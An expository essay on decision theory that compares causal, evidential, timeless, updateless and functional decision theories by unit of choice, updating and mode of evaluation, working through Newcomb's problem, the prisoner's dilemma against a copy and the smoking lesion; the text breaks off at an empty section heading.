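# Action, policy or algorithm: how causal, evidential and logical decision theories compare, with and without updating

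## What choices define a decision theory?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose among its options, given its beliefs and preferences. Most of the philosophers, economists and computer scientists who work on it start from the rule that an agent should take the option with the highest expected utility. A utility is a number that measures how much the agent values an outcome. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability that the outcome will come about if the agent takes that option.

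Causal and evidential decision theorists have disagreed since the 1970s about how to read the words "if it takes the option". Causal decision theorists consider what the option would bring about, while evidential decision theorists consider what the agent should expect on learning that it had taken the option. From 2009 on, writers on the forum LessWrong and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation, proposed a third reading, in which the agent supposes that its decision procedure returns a particular answer wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. In some of their theories, the agent also ranks whole policies instead of single acts, and in some it ranks its options by the probabilities it held before it saw anything. The theories' names (timeless, updateless and functional decision theory, some with version numbers) barely indicate which of these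 changes each theory includes.

### Actions, policies and algorithms

Suppose someone looks out of the window each morning, sees either cloud or a clear sky, and then either takes an umbrella or leaves it at home. We call what she sees an observation (x) and what she then does an action (a). A policy (π) assigns an action to every observation she might make, so π(cloud) is what she does when she sees cloud. With two observations and two actions, she has four possible policies.

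Suppose that 40% of mornings are cloudy, that rain follows half of the cloudy mornings and a tenth of the clear ones, and that the umbrella has no effect on the weather. A dry walk without the umbrella is worth 10 to her, a walk with it is worth 7 whatever the weather, and a soaking is worth 0. Leaving the umbrella behind then has an expected utility of 5 on a cloudy morning and 9 on a clear one.

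| Under cloud | Under a clear sky | Expected utility of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| take | take | 7.0 |
| leave | leave | 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 9 = 7.4 |
| take | leave | 0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 9 = 8.2 |
| leave | take | 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 7 = 6.2 |

She could also find the best row without drawing up the table, by comparing actions each morning after seeing the sky. On a cloudy morning she compares 7 with 5 and takes the umbrella; on a clear one she compares 7 with 9 and leaves it. The two methods agree because a policy's value is a sum with one term for each observation, and what she does on cloudy mornings doesn't affect how her clear mornings go. Where that independence fails, ranking policies and ranking actions can lead to different choices.

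An algorithm is the procedure that produces an agent's choices. One walker might decide whether to take an umbrella by reading a card by the door that says "take it if cloudy, leave it if clear". Another might estimate the chance of rain each morning and calculate the expected value of each option. They follow the same policy by different algorithms. Any number of algorithms can share a policy, since one can always add a step that doesn't affect the choice. Because the two walkers would make the same choice in every situation, an observer could tell them apart only by how they choose, for example by seeing the card or noticing the time spent on arithmetic.

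The kind of option that an agent runs through and ranks is the unit of choice of its decision theory.

### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, is the standard case on which the theories disagree, unlike everyday choices such as whether to take an umbrella. In the version used in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor whose forecasts of this sort have been right 99% of the time has already forecast what the agent will do. She put the million in box B if she expected the agent to one-box, left B empty if she expected the agent to two-box, and then went away.

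The four possible outcomes are $1,001,000 for taking both boxes when B is full, $1,000,000 for taking only B when it is full, $1,000 for taking both when B is empty, and nothing for taking only B when it is empty. Yudkowsky and Soares treat dollars as units of utility, so a second half-million is worth as much as the first.

In Newcomb's problem, taking only box B is good evidence that the box is full, but it does not cause the box to be full. Decision theorists call a problem Newcomblike when the agent's choice is evidence about something it does not cause, usually because someone has predicted or copied the agent.

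The agent in Newcomb's problem sees nothing informative before it chooses, so a policy specifies only one action, and ranking policies is the same as ranking actions. Gary Drescher's 2006 variant makes both boxes transparent, so the agent sees whether box B is full or empty before it chooses. A policy now specifies whether to take one box or both in each case, which gives four possible policies.

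### The common template

Every theory in the comparison fits one formula:

$$\underset{\text{option}}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \sum_{j=1}^{N} U(o_j)\cdot P(\text{OUTCOME}=o_j \mid \text{observation, if any};\ \text{option})$$

Here $o_1$ to $o_N$ are the possible outcomes, $U(o_j)$ is the utility of outcome $o_j$, and argmax returns the option for which the sum is largest. The formula leaves three blanks, and filling them in specifies a decision theory, at least in outline.

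The variable under the argmax is the unit of choice. An agent that maximizes over $a$ ranks actions, while one that maximizes over $\pi$ ranks policies and then applies the highest-ranked policy to what it has observed to get an action.

An updateful theory includes OBS = x, the event that the agent sees x, after the vertical bar, so the agent updates its probabilities on its observation before ranking its options. An updateless theory omits this expression, so the agent ranks its options by the probabilities it had before the observation. This choice makes no difference in a problem without observations.

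The last blank is how the option itself enters the probability. An agent can condition on the news that it takes the option, intervene to make it so, or suppose that its algorithm returns it. Utilities are the same in all three cases. Yudkowsky and Soares borrow a remark that James Joyce, who wrote a standard 1999 book on causal decision theory, made about causal and evidential theories. He said that they value prospects in the same way but differ in the epistemic perspective from which an agent should assess its acts. His theorem on when preferences amount to maximising expected utility leaves that perspective as a free parameter, which Yudkowsky and Soares set in a new way.

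### Conditioning and intervening

Newcomb's problem can be drawn as a graph with three nodes: ACT (one box or two), PREDICTION and PAYOFF. Arrows run from ACT and PREDICTION to PAYOFF, because the money depends on both. Another line joins ACT and PREDICTION, because the two nearly always match. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) draw this line as an arrow from ACT to PREDICTION, but warn that it represents only an association. Changing the act would not change a prediction made yesterday, nor would changing the prediction change the act.

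Suppose the agent initially thinks it is equally likely to take one box or two. The predictor is right 99% of the time either way, so the agent's probability that she predicted one-boxing is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5.

To condition on ACT = one box, the agent treats its act as evidence and updates the probabilities of all variables connected to it by any line in the graph. The probability of a one-boxing forecast rises to 0.99 if the agent conditions on one-boxing and falls to 0.01 if it conditions on two-boxing. To intervene, the agent sets the value of ACT and recomputes only the variables downstream of it along causal arrows. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this operation as do(ACT = one box). Intervening changes PAYOFF, which is downstream of ACT, but the probability of a one-boxing forecast stays at 0.5 whichever act the agent sets, because PREDICTION is not downstream.

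The agent's initial confidence that it will one-box affects the result of intervening but hardly affects the result of conditioning. If the agent had been 90% confident of one-boxing, its probability of a one-boxing forecast would have been 0.892, and intervening on either act would leave that probability unchanged. Conditioning would still yield 0.99 for one-boxing and 0.01 for two-boxing. A conditional probability is undefined when the condition has probability zero, so Yudkowsky and Soares drop from the evidential comparison any act that the agent is certain not to perform.

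If every arrow in the graph stands for a cause, the link between ACT and PREDICTION needs a causal explanation. The usual one is a fourth node, the agent's predisposition, which influences both what the agent does and what the predictor expects. Intervening on ACT removes the arrow from the predisposition to ACT, and so breaks the only route from ACT back to PREDICTION.

MacDermott and colleagues describe how one could measure each quantity. One could estimate the conditional probabilities by watching many similar agents face the boxes and recording what they do and what they get. One could estimate the interventional probabilities with a randomised trial, assigning each agent an act at random and recording what it gets. The predictor must not be able to foresee the random draw, or she would use it to forecast the assigned act.

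On an ordinary morning, conditioning and intervening give the same result for a walker deciding whether to take her umbrella. Someone who hears only that she took it should raise their estimate of rain, because she tends to take it when it is cloudy. But she has seen the sky herself, and once she has updated on it, her own act gives her no further evidence about the weather. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, conditioning, intervening and supposing an output of the algorithm all give the same answer if every correlation between the act and the rest of the world runs through the act's effects.

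### Supposing an output of the algorithm

The remaining kind of evaluation starts from the idea that a decision is the result of a computation. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Neither causes the other to show it, but it makes little sense to imagine the sum coming out differently on only one of them. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of both calculators "subjunctively depends" on the function they compute. They say the same of Newcomb's predictor and the agent, because the predictor has an accurate model of the agent's decision procedure. On this view, an agent that supposes "my procedure returns one-boxing" lets the forecast vary along with the act. It does not vary things that merely happen to correlate with the act, just as supposing that one of two coincidentally pink calculators is green gives no reason to suppose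 that the other is green too.

Wei Dai had described such consequences earlier in a forum post, *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). He asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm with access to its own source code S and an input X containing all its memories and sensory data, and considers what follows if S, given X, returns the output Y rather than Z. Any program that calls S with input X will receive Y, so the choice also determines how that program runs from there. The same is true of programs that never call S but use a logically equivalent routine.

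In a logical counterfactual, the agent supposes that its algorithm returns a certain output wherever anyone runs or predicts it, and works out what the world would then be like. Yudkowsky and Soares write this supposition as true(...). An algorithm returns only one output on a given input, so all but one of the suppositions the agent needs are logically impossible, and nobody has yet given the operator a generally accepted definition.

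### The formulas

Write ALG(x) for the output of the agent's decision algorithm on observation x. Causal and evidential decision theory in their usual forms, CDT and EDT, then look like this:

$$\text{CDT}(x)=\underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \sum_{j} U(o_j)\,P(\text{OUTCOME}=o_j \mid \text{OBS}=x,\ \mathrm{do}(\text{ACT}=a))$$

$$\text{EDT}(x)=\underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \sum_{j} U(o_j)\,P(\text{OUTCOME}=o_j \mid \text{OBS}=x,\ \text{ACT}=a)$$

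The whole quarrel between them fits inside the "do". An agent of either sort ranks actions, and does so after updating.

In *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), Yudkowsky extended the causal graphs of CDT with nodes for computations and represented the decision-maker as one of those computations. In the present notation his theory, TDT, keeps the update and changes the supposition:

$$\text{TDT}(x)=\underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \sum_{j} U(o_j)\,P(\text{OUTCOME}=o_j \mid \text{OBS}=x,\ \mathrm{true}(\text{ALG}(x)=a))$$

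Delete the update as well, and the result is the first version of Dai's updateless decision theory, UDT1. Functional decision theory (FDT), in the version that Yudkowsky and Soares print, has the same form:

$$\text{UDT1}(x)=\text{FDT}_{\text{action}}(x)=\underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \sum_{j} U(o_j)\,P(\text{OUTCOME}=o_j \mid \mathrm{true}(\text{ALG}(x)=a))$$

This formula still uses the observation x, but as part of the supposition. The LessWrong wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* (2025) describes UDT1 as EDT with the observations dropped, which is correct only for the probabilities. Suppose the walker dropped OBS = x from the EDT formula and left ACT = a as it was. She would compare her average morning with the umbrella (7) to her average morning without it (9, if she usually leaves it only under a clear sky), and would leave it at home even under black cloud. The UDT1 formula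 instead has her suppose that her algorithm returns "take" on seeing cloud. Her clear mornings then contribute the same amount to both sides of the comparison. Taking the umbrella under cloud gives 8.2 over all mornings and leaving it gives 7.4, so she takes it. Yudkowsky and Soares explain the difference using their graph: when the observation changes, a CDT agent changes what it conditions on, while an FDT agent changes which node it intervenes on.

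Dai's own formula looks rather different, because his outcomes are histories of programs. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, tidied it up as

$$EU_X(Y)=\sum_{E} M(X,Y,E)\,U(E)$$

where E is a list of execution histories, one for each program that the agent cares about, and M(X,Y,E) is the probability of those histories if the algorithm were to return Y on input X. Dai calls M a "mathematical intuition" and leaves its workings open. It does the job of the whole P(...) expression above. The input X appears in it as an argument, and at no point does the agent set the probability of some programs to zero and rescale the rest. A program that the output cannot affect adds the same amount to every option, so the agent can leave it out of the comparison.

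In 2010 Dai replaced UDT1 with UDT1.1, in which the agent ranks policies. FDT has a policy version too. Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a footnote that they prefer it, although they print only the action version, on the grounds that the difference never matters in the problems they discuss. Both come out as

$$\pi^{*}=\underset{\pi}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \sum_{j} U(o_j)\,P(\text{OUTCOME}=o_j \mid \mathrm{true}(\text{ALG}=\pi)),\qquad \text{UDT1.1}(x)=\text{FDT}_{\text{policy}}(x)=\pi^{*}(x)$$

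where ALG = π means that the algorithm returns π(x) for every x. McAllister points out a practical consequence. The search for π* uses no input at all, so an agent with a good memory could do it once, before seeing anything, and afterwards only look up the answer.

### The theories side by side

| Theory | Unit of choice | Updates on the observation? | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | action | yes | causal |
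| EDT | action | yes | conditional |
| TDT | action | yes | logical |
| UDT1 | action | no | logical |
| FDT, action version | action | no | logical |
| UDT1.1 | policy | no | logical |
| FDT, policy version | policy | no | logical |
| UDT2 | algorithm | no | logical |
| Logical decision theory (LDT) | unspecified | unspecified | logical |

LDT is an umbrella name for every theory with "logical" in the last column. UDT2 is a later sketch by Dai, and its row is a reconstruction. EDT's entry could also read "evidential", because "conditional" and "evidential" name the same evaluation. "Conditional" describes the mathematical operation, while "evidential" describes the attitude of an agent that treats its own act as evidence.

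Three units of choice, two answers about updating and three kinds of evaluation make eighteen combinations, and the named theories in the table fill six. Most of the other twelve are unfilled for lack of interest, but policy-CDT and policy-EDT have defenders. In both, the agent ranks whole policies without updating. Policy-CDT evaluates a policy by intervening on it, while policy-EDT conditions on it.

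Each label also covers more than one theory. *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (Bensinger, 2021) records a conversation between researchers at MIRI and staff of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In it, Bensinger observes that philosophers have interpreted CDT and EDT in dozens of ways but still speak of two theories, whereas people around MIRI would count many more. Each of the several accounts of causation yields its own CDT. Some versions of EDT add steps, such as Richard Jeffrey's ratification procedure, that can reverse the plain formula's verdict. The meaning of FDT is even less settled. In the same conversation, Abram Demski of MIRI describes it as a framework that "may or may not be updateless", and Bensinger replies that its inventors meant only the updateless kind. A formula containing "do" or "true" shows which family a theory belongs to, but doesn't specify how to compute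 the number.

The largest such gap is between theories that share the entry "logical". Yudkowsky and Soares could not define their "true" operator, so their official formula uses Pearl's do operation on a graph in which one node stands for the output of the FDT algorithm. The agent therefore treats a logical fact as something it can intervene on causally. Dai hopes for something closer to EDT. According to a remark by Soares that Bensinger quotes, Dai wants the agent to condition on the logical fact, using a probability distribution that represents uncertainty about logic. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this in a footnote as an "evidential version of FDT". UDT1 and the action version of FDT thus have the same entries and formula, but Dai disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about what the formula's central symbol means.

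### Two other ways to cut the field

In that exchange, Scott Garrabrant, also at MIRI, proposed arranging the theories in a cube with three binary axes: whether the agent regards itself as an algorithm or a physical object, whether it evaluates options as CDT or EDT does, and whether it is updateless or updateful. The theories that the table above calls "logical" are on the algorithm side of the first axis, but they can still evaluate options in either way. FDT as published is "algorithm, CDT, updateless" and Dai's theory is "algorithm, EDT, updateless", so they differ only on the second axis. The usual CDT and EDT are both physical and updateful. In Garrabrant's view, the FDT paper was mostly about the first axis, which most decision theorists had not considered. He regards the second as controversial and suspects that the choice between CDT and EDT may stop making sense once an agent identifies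 with its algorithm in the right way.

The cube has eight positions, but none of them specifies the unit of choice. Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy asked whether "algorithm" simply meant ranking policies. Demski thought not, and split the first axis into three, which gives twelve positions. An agent may take itself to control the act of one physical instance, one act performed by all its instances, or a whole policy. Someone can accept that all copies of an agent act together and still think only about the current act. Demski suspects that many LessWrong readers once thought this way, and were comfortable with Newcomb's problem but confused by the version with transparent boxes. He also credits TDT with the idea that one controls one's policy, which is hard to reconcile with the word "action" in TDT's row.

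MacDermott and colleagues go the other way and get down to six. They give the agent's decision rule a node of its own in the graph, next to the node for the decision, and arrange the theories by two questions:

| | Evidential | Causal | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateful | EDT | CDT | updateful FDT |
| Updateless | policy-EDT | policy-CDT | FDT |

The columns represent the choice between physical and algorithmic self-description as a difference between two notions of causation. The illustration is an agent whose opponent runs identical source code. "Intervening on my policy" can mean changing the physical result of compiling the code on one's own machine, which leaves the opponent's policy unchanged, or changing how that code compiles everywhere, which changes the opponent's policy too. The updateless agent follows policy-CDT under the physical notion and FDT under the logical one.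 Carlsmith had mentioned in the exchange that he was in the habit of simplifying FDT to "updateless CDT", which omits this distinction.

The evidential column does not split in the same way, because an agent's decision is evidence about what similar agents decide in similar situations, and their decisions are evidence about its own. An agent that conditions therefore doesn't need to settle whether it is an algorithm or a body. This argument removes two of Garrabrant's eight positions, and it is convincing as long as the agent's probabilities reflect the connection between its own act and those of its copies. It also means that MacDermott and colleagues have to move Dai's theory out of the evidential column, even though Dai says he wants to condition. They classify it under logical causation because it seems to use the same kind of dependence as FDT, but they concede that the two theories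 are hard to compare while neither has a full formal definition.

TDT has combined logical evaluation with updating since 2010, although MacDermott and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, updateful FDT had not appeared in the literature before. Demski writes that "Updateful FDT is basically TDT" in the same exchange from which they take Garrabrant's axes. They can fairly claim a new construction of updateful FDT, in which they reverse the arrow between the decision rule and the decision so that choosing the act logically affects the rule.

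Their scheme also has a drawback. "Updateless" in their table means both that the agent does not condition on its observation and that it ranks decision rules. They bundle the two because an agent that ranks rules while still conditioning on what it has seen will almost never act differently from one that ranks acts, and it is hard even to construct a sensible problem where it would. That justifies leaving out one mixed case, but the table also has no cell for the other, UDT1, which does not update yet ranks single acts. Dai replaced UDT1 with UDT1.1 because he had found a problem in which the two behave differently.

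## Which action do causal, conditional and logical theories recommend?

When the agent observes nothing before it chooses, TDT, UDT1, UDT1.1 and both versions of FDT use the same formula, so we can treat them as a single logical theory and compare it with CDT and EDT. Together, Newcomb's problem and two others distinguish the three theories.

| Problem | CDT | EDT | Logical theory |
|---|---|---|---|
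| Newcomb's problem | two boxes | one box | one box |
| Prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
| Smoking lesion | smoke | refrain, unless the agent knows its own inclinations | smoke |

### Computing Newcomb's problem

An EDT agent that faces a 99% accurate predictor values its two acts as follows:

$$\text{one box: } 0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.01 \times 0 = 990{,}000$$

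$$\text{two boxes: } 0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.99 \times 1{,}000 = 11{,}000$$

It takes one box, and would do so with a far worse predictor. One-boxing comes out ahead whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

A CDT agent needs one more number, its credence c that box B is full. Intervening on the act leaves c where it was:

$$\text{one box: } 1{,}000{,}000\,c$$

$$\text{two boxes: } 1{,}001{,}000\,c + 1{,}000\,(1-c) = 1{,}000{,}000\,c + 1{,}000$$

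Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one, whether c is 0.01 or 0.99, so the agent takes both. It should also expect the predictor to have followed this reasoning, so it should expect c to be near zero and its winnings to be near $1,000.

Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, weight each outcome of an act by the agent's credence in the statement "if I were to do this, that would happen". Kment explains in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* that causal theorists usually judge such a statement by imagining that the world runs exactly as it did until just before the act, then departs from its actual course just enough for the agent to act differently. The predictor filled box B or left it empty yesterday, so its contents are the same whichever act the agent imagines.

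A logical supposition changes the forecast along with the act, so it gives $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two.

The figures match EDT's, but they depend on how the predictor works. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) imagine that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, and that the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed agent following their logical theory, FDT, then takes both boxes, because the forecast doesn't depend on its algorithm. An EDT agent that knows its eye colour does the same, since its act gives it no further evidence about the forecast. But if it didn't know its eye colour, and most people with other eye colours took one box, it would take one box too, because doing so would be evidence that its eyes aren't blue and that the opaque box is full.

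People often object that an FDT agent should switch to taking both boxes at the last moment. It knows that it one-boxes, so it is nearly certain that box B is full, and taking both boxes would add $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the agent's confidence depends on what its algorithm returns. To imagine taking both boxes, the agent has to imagine the algorithm returning a different output, and in that imagined case box B is probably empty.

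### Dominance and what it assumes

Nozick's best-known argument for taking both boxes needs no probabilities. Box B is either full or empty, and in each case the agent gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes than by taking only Box B. Decision theorists therefore say that two-boxing dominates one-boxing.

Dominance reasoning goes wrong when the act affects which case obtains. A cyclist could argue that, whether or not a thief takes her bicycle, she is better off not having bothered to lock it. This argument is bad because locking the bicycle makes theft less likely. Dominance reasoning therefore usually comes with the condition, which Yudkowsky states when he sets out the case for taking two boxes, that the choice must not causally affect which case obtains. Newcomb's problem meets this condition but fails a different one, that the cases be probabilistically independent of the act. According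 to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the choice between these two kinds of independence separates CDT from EDT.

Richard Jeffrey's evidential theory needs neither condition. The textbook chapter *Decision Theory* presents this as an advance on Leonard Savage's earlier theory, because Jeffrey's also applies where states depend probabilistically on acts. Jeffrey weights each state by its probability given the act, so the cyclist can get the right answer without first deciding what causes what. Evidential theorists regard this as a virtue, but causal theorists think the theory leaves out what makes locking the bicycle worthwhile, which is the lock's effect on the risk of theft.

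Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that dominance can't settle the dispute, because each way of supposing an act has its own version of dominance. If the agent holds fixed the link between forecast and choice instead of the forecast itself, it loses money by switching from one box to two. This is an adequate reply to someone who offers dominance as independent support for CDT.

It doesn't answer another argument that Kment traces to Nozick. An agent that knew what was in box B would take both boxes, whatever the contents were. It seems odd for the agent to take only box B now when it is sure it would not do so with better information. This is awkward for EDT and TDT, because an agent following either theory would take both boxes if it could see inside. The premise is false under FDT, at least where the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a full box, but that depends on FDT not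 updating.

Some critics attack the counterfactuals on which the causal calculation relies. *Two-boxing is irrational* argues that an agent that hasn't yet decided has very good reason to assert "If I were to two-box, I would only get $1,000", given how probable that result is if it two-boxes. On this reading, the question "what would happen if?" favours one-boxing. Similarly, Dorst argues in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory* that friends of Gibbard and Harper's approach must either accept something much closer to EDT than they expected or stop explaining CDT by counterfactuals. Causal theorists can reply that they always meant the reading that holds the past fixed, not the everyday one. That position is consistent, but it gets less support from ordinary talk of what "would" happen than Gibbard and Harper's opening question suggests.

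One-boxers also argue that their choice is better because they win more money. David Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) contains the standard reply that there was no million for the two-boxers to take by the time they chose.

### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

Two players in separate rooms each choose whether to cooperate or defect. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) works through a version in which the players are identical deterministic agents and each knows this. The first number in each cell is the agent's payoff.

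| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Agent defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let p be a CDT agent's credence that the copy will cooperate. Intervening on its own act doesn't change p, because neither player's act causes the other's. Cooperating is worth 2p + 0(1 − p) = 2p, and defecting is worth 3p + 1(1 − p) = 2p + 1. Defecting is better by 1 whatever the value of p. Both players reason this way, so both defect and each gets 1.

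If an EDT agent learned that it had cooperated, it would also learn that its copy had cooperated. Conditioning on the agent's action therefore gives a value of 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so the agent cooperates. The logical theory gives the same values, but they are calculated by supposing an output of the function that both players compute.

The two routes can lead to different choices when the players match for some other reason. Suppose the opponent is a stranger from the agent's home town, where people tend to choose alike, and a match is 90% likely whatever the agent does. An EDT agent then values cooperating at 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and defecting at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2, so it cooperates, as it would at any matching rate above 75%. A logical theorist must first ask why the townspeople match. If they reason alike, the agent should treat the stranger as a rough copy. If they match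 only because the town's water makes them irritable, the match gives no reason to cooperate. Soares and Fallenstein think it prudent to cooperate against a 90% match, but Levinstein and Soares concede that nobody yet has a full theory of when two different algorithms are similar enough to vary together.

Lewis showed in 1979 that this dilemma has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. The copy's cooperation corresponds to a full box, and defecting corresponds to taking the extra $1,000. Gibbard and Harper, Lewis and Joyce all accept that defecting against a perfect copy is rational. Soares and Fallenstein note that a programmer who could rewrite one player after the copying but before the game should make that player defect, and CDT correctly recommends this. A programmer who writes the code before the copying should write a player that cooperates. A CDT agent defects during the game because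 it reasons like the programmer who rewrites one player, as if it could change its own choice without changing its copy's.

### The smoking lesion

In both problems so far, something in the world resembles the agent's reasoning. In Brian Skyrms's smoking lesion problem, from 1980, nothing does, though the agent's choice is still correlated with the outcome. A woman is deciding whether to smoke in a world where smoking doesn't cause lung cancer. An arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also causes fatal cancer in 99% of those who have it, while only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer. She can't tell whether she has the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that smoking is worth $1,000 to her and that not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000.

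If smokers are exactly the people with the lesion, the arithmetic is the same as in Newcomb's problem, as Gibbard and Harper noticed. Conditioning gives 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000 for refraining and 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000 for smoking, so a naive EDT agent refrains. Intervening doesn't change the probability of cancer, so smoking is better by $1,000. Most people find the causal answer obviously right, because refraining doesn't improve her health. Lewis called the evidential policy "managing the news".

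The logical theory agrees with CDT, since the lesion neither runs her algorithm nor predicts it, but the calculation is awkward because the lesion changes what she likes. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore give her two possible utility functions, one that values smoking at $1,000 and one that values it at −$1, and she doesn't know which is hers. Each utility function has its own algorithm. She supposes an output of the algorithm with the $1,000 function, which doesn't change the probability that she has the lesion. If that probability is 0.2, there is a 0.2 chance that this algorithm controls what she does, so supposing that it returns "smoke" adds 0.2 × $1,000 = $200.

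Gibbard and Harper argued that a consistent agent must either take both boxes and smoke, or take one box and refrain. In each problem, something beyond the agent's influence settles whether it gets the million, and the agent then decides whether to accept a sure thousand. Yudkowsky and Soares reply with a thought experiment of Yudkowsky's in which a CDT agent can bind itself in advance. The agent will bind itself to one-boxing before the predictor makes her forecast, since that causes her to fill the box. It will refuse to bind itself to not smoking, which wouldn't help it at any time. So the problems differ even by CDT's own standards. A causal theorist can grant this and still deny that the difference matters once the forecast has been made, which is when the agent in Newcomb's problem has to choose.

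Lesions are also harder for the logical theory than the smoking case suggests. A lesion can't alter what a mathematical function returns, so it can affect the act only by changing which algorithm the agent runs or by bypassing that algorithm. *Cheating Death in Damascus* examines a case of Joyce's in which the agent can shoot a despot. A hit is worth 10, a miss −30, and not shooting 0. A fifth of the population have a lesion that calms their nerves but ruins their aim. Of these people, 80% shoot, and all who shoot miss. Only 10% of the others shoot, and they always hit. Two-thirds of those who shoot therefore have the lesion. Conditioning on shooting gives an expected value of (2/3) × −30 + (1/3) × 10, or about −16.7, so EDT recommends not shooting.

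Levinstein and Soares specify a version in which some agents shoot or abstain automatically and the rest do whatever FDT recommends. Among the agents who follow FDT, the lesion is no more common than usual, so the expected value of shooting is 0.2 × −30 + 0.8 × 10 = 2. FDT therefore recommends shooting, even though people who shoot do badly on average. They argue that the bad average comes from the agents who act automatically, whatever FDT recommends. That seems right for the version they describe, but they admit that other versions have other correct answers, and the original story doesn't specify which version applies.

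### The tickle defence

Evidential theorists reply to the smoking lesion problem that if the lesion works by making people want to smoke, the woman can notice whether she wants to. Once she has noticed the urge (the "tickle"), smoking gives her no further evidence that she has the lesion.

If she feels the urge and concludes that she has the lesion, her chance of escaping cancer is 1% whether she smokes or not, so smoking is worth $11,000 and refraining $10,000. If she feels no urge, her chance is 99% either way, so smoking is worth $991,000 and refraining $990,000, assuming she would still enjoy the cigarette. An EDT agent that knows its own inclinations smokes in both cases. Ellery Eells developed this defence in 1984 and argued that, in most cases, sufficient self-knowledge keeps EDT from recommending acts merely because they are evidence of good outcomes.

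Yudkowsky and Soares observe that the defence, like Jeffrey's ratification procedure, can also produce a version of EDT that takes both boxes. This is a drawback for anyone who likes EDT because it one-boxes. If the predictor went by an inclination that the agent can feel, then the agent's choice is no further evidence about box B. Whether EDT still one-boxes depends on whether the predictor can foresee something about the final choice that the agent can't detect in itself beforehand. The usual statement of the problem gives only the predictor's 99% accuracy, which doesn't settle this.

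The defence also raises the question of whether the smoking lesion can be a consistent problem for an EDT agent. The agent has to choose without knowing her own desires, which Eells found contrived. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, and they also object to the statistics. In a population of naive EDT agents everyone refrains, with or without the lesion, so smoking and the lesion aren't correlated. The problem therefore needs an agent who lives among people who decide in some other way and who doesn't know that she differs from them. Yudkowsky and Soares call the smoking lesion "badly confused", say that EDT can "rightfully claim abuse", and recommend that philosophers drop the problem. MacDermott and colleagues list it among problems that philosophers doubt are well defined.

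That doesn't answer the objection that EDT recommends managing the news. Soares and Fallenstein constructed a blackmail problem in which an EDT agent pays for good news even with perfect self-knowledge, though the agent receives a letter before it chooses. The smoking lesion is weak evidence against EDT, and no stronger as evidence for the logical theory, which many readers first meet as the theory that one-boxes and smokes.

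### Acts the agent is sure it won't take

If everyone refrains, smoking has probability zero, and EDT can't evaluate it. Soares and Fallenstein think this will happen to any EDT agent with a good enough description of a deterministic world, because every act but one is incompatible with that description and so has probability zero.

Leaving out acts that the agent is certain it won't take can lead it to do anything, as Wolfgang Spohn pointed out in 1977. An EDT agent that is certain it will take a $1 bill rather than a $100 bill has only one act left to consider, and it takes the $1. This makes its belief correct, so the agent never finds a mistake in its beliefs.

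Soares and Fallenstein's cosmic-ray example is meant to show that the problem remains even if the agent is never quite certain which action it will take. In the example, an agent almost always takes the worse of two options, and takes the better one only if a cosmic ray has hit it. Given that it takes the better option, it has been damaged and would pay a large sum for a reset, so the worse option looks better. In a later version by Yudkowsky and Soares, the agent chooses between the $1 and $100 bills, and anyone hit by a ray must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. Conditional on taking the $100, the agent expects to end up $900 poorer, so it takes the $1.

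How serious this problem is depends on how confident the agent must be that it will choose badly. Suppose that a ray reverses the agent's choice once in a million times. The agent will then take the $100 as long as its credence that it intends to do so is above roughly nine in a million. The problem therefore arises only for an agent that is already almost certain it will take the $1, and an evidential theorist may fairly ask how a sensible agent came to believe that. Soares and Fallenstein would not be satisfied with this answer, because they want a procedure that identifies the best act from any accurate description of the agent and its surroundings. If the agent takes the $1 according to that description, EDT provides no basis for concluding that it ought not to.

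CDT and the logical theory both recommend taking the $100, since neither treats the supposed act as evidence of a ray. But the logical theory has a related problem, because ordinary conditional probability cannot handle its impossible suppositions either.

### Counterexamples to causal decision theory

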